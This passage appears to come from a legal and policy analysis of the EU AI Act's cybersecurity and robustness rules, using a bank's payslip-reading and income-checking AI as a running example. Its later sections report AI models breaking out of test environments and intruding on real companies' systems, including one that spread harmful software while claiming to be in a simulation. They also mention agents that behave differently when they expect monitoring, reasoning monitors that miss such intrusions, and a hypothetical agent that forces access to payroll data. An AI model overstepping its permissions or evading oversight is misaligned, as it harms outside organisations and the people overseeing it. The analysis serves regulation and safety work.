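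AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and two later models substantially exceeded that trend. Work on prEN 18282, the EU's draft cybersecurity standard for AI, began in October 2024, and CEN-CENELEC plan to publish it in January 2027. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the length would grow more than 50-fold between those dates. AISI cautions that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The skills it measures also matter more for attacks on servers and model weights than for hiding text in a payslip, which takes hardly any skill.

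These results are a good reason not to fix a list of attacks or an attacker's budget in a legal text that takes years to amend, but they don't justify letting developers leave their assumptions about attackers unrecorded. A rule can require the bank to record what it assumes attackers know and can do, and to revise the record when new evidence contradicts it. It can also combine a fixed list of threats with a duty to consider others, as UN Regulation No. 155 does for vehicles.

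### Results that nobody can compare

Suppose the bank is choosing a language model. One supplier reports that attacks succeed 2% of the time and another reports 6%, but the second supplier may have tried harder attacks. A common test would let the bank compare the two models, but Article 15 does not supply one. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article states general objectives without metrics or thresholds.

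They also explain that a common test is hard to write because the right test depends on what a system is for, what data it uses and what kind of model it contains. They compare two studies of AI systems that look for disease in medical images and use the same broad type of neural network. One team ran six kinds of attack, each at three strengths, on software that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and measured how often the attacks succeeded. The other team trained a model to look for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, and checked whether it still worked on American X-rays.

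Attacking the kidney software and trying the tuberculosis software on American patients measure different things, so neither test can replace the other. The comparison is weaker as an argument about security, because it shows which tests two research teams chose, not that attackers would ignore chest X-rays. A hospital might want both tests. A security rule could require attack tests for both products if it let the kind and strength of attack vary.

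A success rate can mislead even when it describes a single product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the rate describes one test session and may not be reproducible. They also advise against using it alone to compare different applications, because each needs its own test questions. A banking chatbot, for example, needs questions about banking.

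Products that do the same job are easier to compare, because a tester can run two payslip readers on the same documents the same number of times. The bank could not use a common score to judge whether a payslip reader is more secure than an X-ray system, but no customer has to choose between those two.

### Something to enforce

With a pass mark, an authority would only have to show that the system scored too low, and would no longer have to establish what level of cybersecurity was appropriate. The provider would know in advance what score the system needed.

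But a provider that knows the test can prepare for that test alone, as the Chinese standard allows. This can happen without cheating, because a team that reruns the same attacks after every change will gradually fix the weaknesses they reveal and may leave others open. Research cited in *Regulating AI Agents* indicates a further problem, that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise.

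A pass mark can also protect a provider from enforcement. If the bank passes the prescribed test and a new kind of attack then succeeds, it can reply that it complied with the law. An open duty lets the authority act on a danger that nobody had listed.

Authorities could make it harder for providers to prepare for tests by keeping some of them secret and changing them regularly. The European Commission can already evaluate general-purpose models itself. However, providers would find a secret test harder to contest, and the authority would need experts to keep writing new attacks. Secret tests would also do little for systems like the bank's, which no outsider has to examine before use.

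### A general standard with parts that can change

Tamponi and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that a standard written for every kind of AI may be so general that it permits superficial compliance, while a detailed one that isn't updated will eventually recommend obsolete methods. They note that benchmarks can become obsolete within months. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general requirements that are also "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for particular uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible.

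Like Bisconti and Galisai, they propose layered standards instead. A general standard would contain shared terms, principles and the minimum evidence that every provider must produce. Standards for particular fields, such as healthcare, would list the disturbances that matter in that field, their causes and possible remedies. The standards bodies would also maintain a repository of current tests, metrics and benchmarks, and record their limitations. Providers could report their experience and propose new methods. These methods would remain optional until an official update.

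At the bank, the general standard would require a statement of what must stay stable (the loan decision) and under which conditions (a recession, or hidden text in a document). A standard for credit scoring would list the threats to systems that read applicants' documents, and the repository would point to the latest tests for hidden text. Tamponi and colleagues include deliberate attacks under robustness, so the scheme would also suit the part of Article 15 that the Act calls cybersecurity.

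The repository is the weakest part of the proposal. Only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, so a provider could ignore a harder new test in the repository and still keep that legal benefit. Providers also have a reason to propose easy methods. The standards bodies would have to filter these out quickly, and they have already missed two deadlines for the AI Act's standards. The general standard could partly solve this by requiring each provider to use the current test for its field or explain in its documentation why another test is at least as hard. An authority could then enforce this requirement, and the standards bodies could update the tests without rewriting the standard.

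### When the AI is the intruder

Most of these rules, detailed or not, assume that somebody attacks the AI system. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed cases in which the AI itself broke into other systems. OpenAI announced on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that they reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its longer assessment, published in September, added a fourth.

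All four happened in cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. In each, a Claude model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. None of the instructions specified which systems it was allowed to enter. The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that come with Anthropic's products, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

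Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after identifying its surroundings as real, although in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It released harmful software that reached 15 outside systems, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the systems were real, Mythos 5 still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

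In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. It now identified two faults in the models: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It found no attempt by the models to hide evidence, coordinate with other agents or pursue goals beyond the task.

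A configuration error can't explain every case of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

In Anthropic's four cases, Claude breached the security of other organisations' systems, although nobody had attacked Claude. Lin and colleagues define safety problems as unintended harm and security problems as deliberate attacks. Under those definitions, each case was a safety failure at Anthropic but looked like a security failure to the victims.

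### Security, robustness or loss of control

Article 15 does not apply yet, and cybersecurity exercises are not among the Act's high-risk uses. To test the article's wording, suppose that in 2028 the bank turns its language model into an agent that contacts employers' systems to confirm applicants' incomes. One employer's payroll system denies it access. Although nobody has manipulated the agent, it gets in anyway to finish the check and reads the pay records of the whole staff.

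Article 15(5) requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to change how the system behaves. The only third party here is the employer, which is the victim. If the payroll system were a high-risk AI system, its provider would have to make it resist the bank's agent, but this requirement would not oblige the bank to restrain that agent. An authority could rely on the broader duty in paragraph 1 to achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity. The bank would answer that paragraph 5 describes cybersecurity as protecting the system, rather than protecting others from it.

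*Regulating AI Agents* finds the article's list of attacks poorly suited even to agents that an outsider has hijacked. The list focuses on tampering with data, models or inputs, but an agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

Robustness fits the payroll case better. Article 15(4) covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, especially those caused by interaction with people or other systems. *Regulating AI Agents* considers this the part of Article 15 best suited to agents, but argues that its scope in the Act is narrow, mainly backup systems and fail-safe plans. On that view, an agent that pursues its goal in an unintended way is largely outside the article. The wording allows a broader reading, since it provides only that backups "may" achieve robustness. An authority could reasonably call the agent's response to a refusal an error within the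 system.

Article 9, on risk management, may be the stronger basis. It covers foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and reading the staff's pay records interferes with their right to data protection. But the article covers only risks the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information. *Regulating AI Agents* concludes that it may therefore miss harm from behaviour that no provider anticipated. After the disclosures of 2026, however, a provider would struggle to call this behaviour unforeseeable.

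Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and many agents for programming or office work will not be high-risk. Under draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider explicitly rules out high-risk uses in all relevant material, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if the rest of the material shows that such uses are feasible and foreseeable.

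For the most capable models, the code of practice covers the case more directly, because loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must examine. *Regulating AI Agents* describes loss of control as behaviour that escapes effective human oversight. One of the four incidents took place in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August at the earliest. It is hard to call oversight effective when a break-in goes unnoticed for that long, though Anthropic could point out that its models kept to their assigned task and hid nothing. The Act's exemption for research and testing before release could still put such cases outside the law.

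The code's security measures are less help. They treat a model as an insider that might copy itself out of the company, which protects the company's weights but not other organisations' computers. On safety, *Regulating AI Agents* considers the code's requirements comparatively comprehensive, especially if developers watch an agent over a long task instead of testing single answers. It doubts the safeguards will work as well against an agent that gradually adopts a harmful strategy as against a single harmful request.

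In the United States, CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers security risks that don't involve an attacker. It counts the behaviour of "uncompromised models" as a security risk if it threatens the confidentiality, availability or integrity of systems or data, for example because a model pursues the wrong objective. The bank's agent would fit that description. But the document only asks for comments, which were due by 9 March, and imposes no duties on developers.

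### Who can restrain the agent

Several companies can influence what an agent does. In Anthropic's incidents, one company supplied the model and another built the exercise. The bank's supplier trains the model, but the bank decides which tools and permissions the agent gets. *Regulating AI Agents* criticises the Act for requiring little of deployers, who may have the most control over an agent in use.

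The 2026 amendment helps companies that turn a general-purpose system into a high-risk one and so become its provider. Under Article 25(2), the original provider must tell them about known limitations and failures and give them technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

Some security measures work whether or not there is an attacker. ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, which would limit the damage from a hijacked agent or an overzealous one. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the partner's exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

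Monitoring is less certain. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught this behaviour in the company's tests. Another monitor, which reads the model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated.

Testing for this threat also requires a different design. Testers give the agent a task it cannot complete within its permitted limits and observe whether it stops, rather than playing an attacker. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that combined such a task with mixed signs of simulation and reality, and it found no sign of behaviour this serious in its checks before release. It has since added tests of this kind. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

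The bank could test its agent in the same way with a payroll system that refuses access, but neither Article 15 nor the code of practice sets a maximum rate of intrusion. The result would also be hard to interpret, because Anthropic's newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. The 30% figure may therefore not predict what they would do on a real network.
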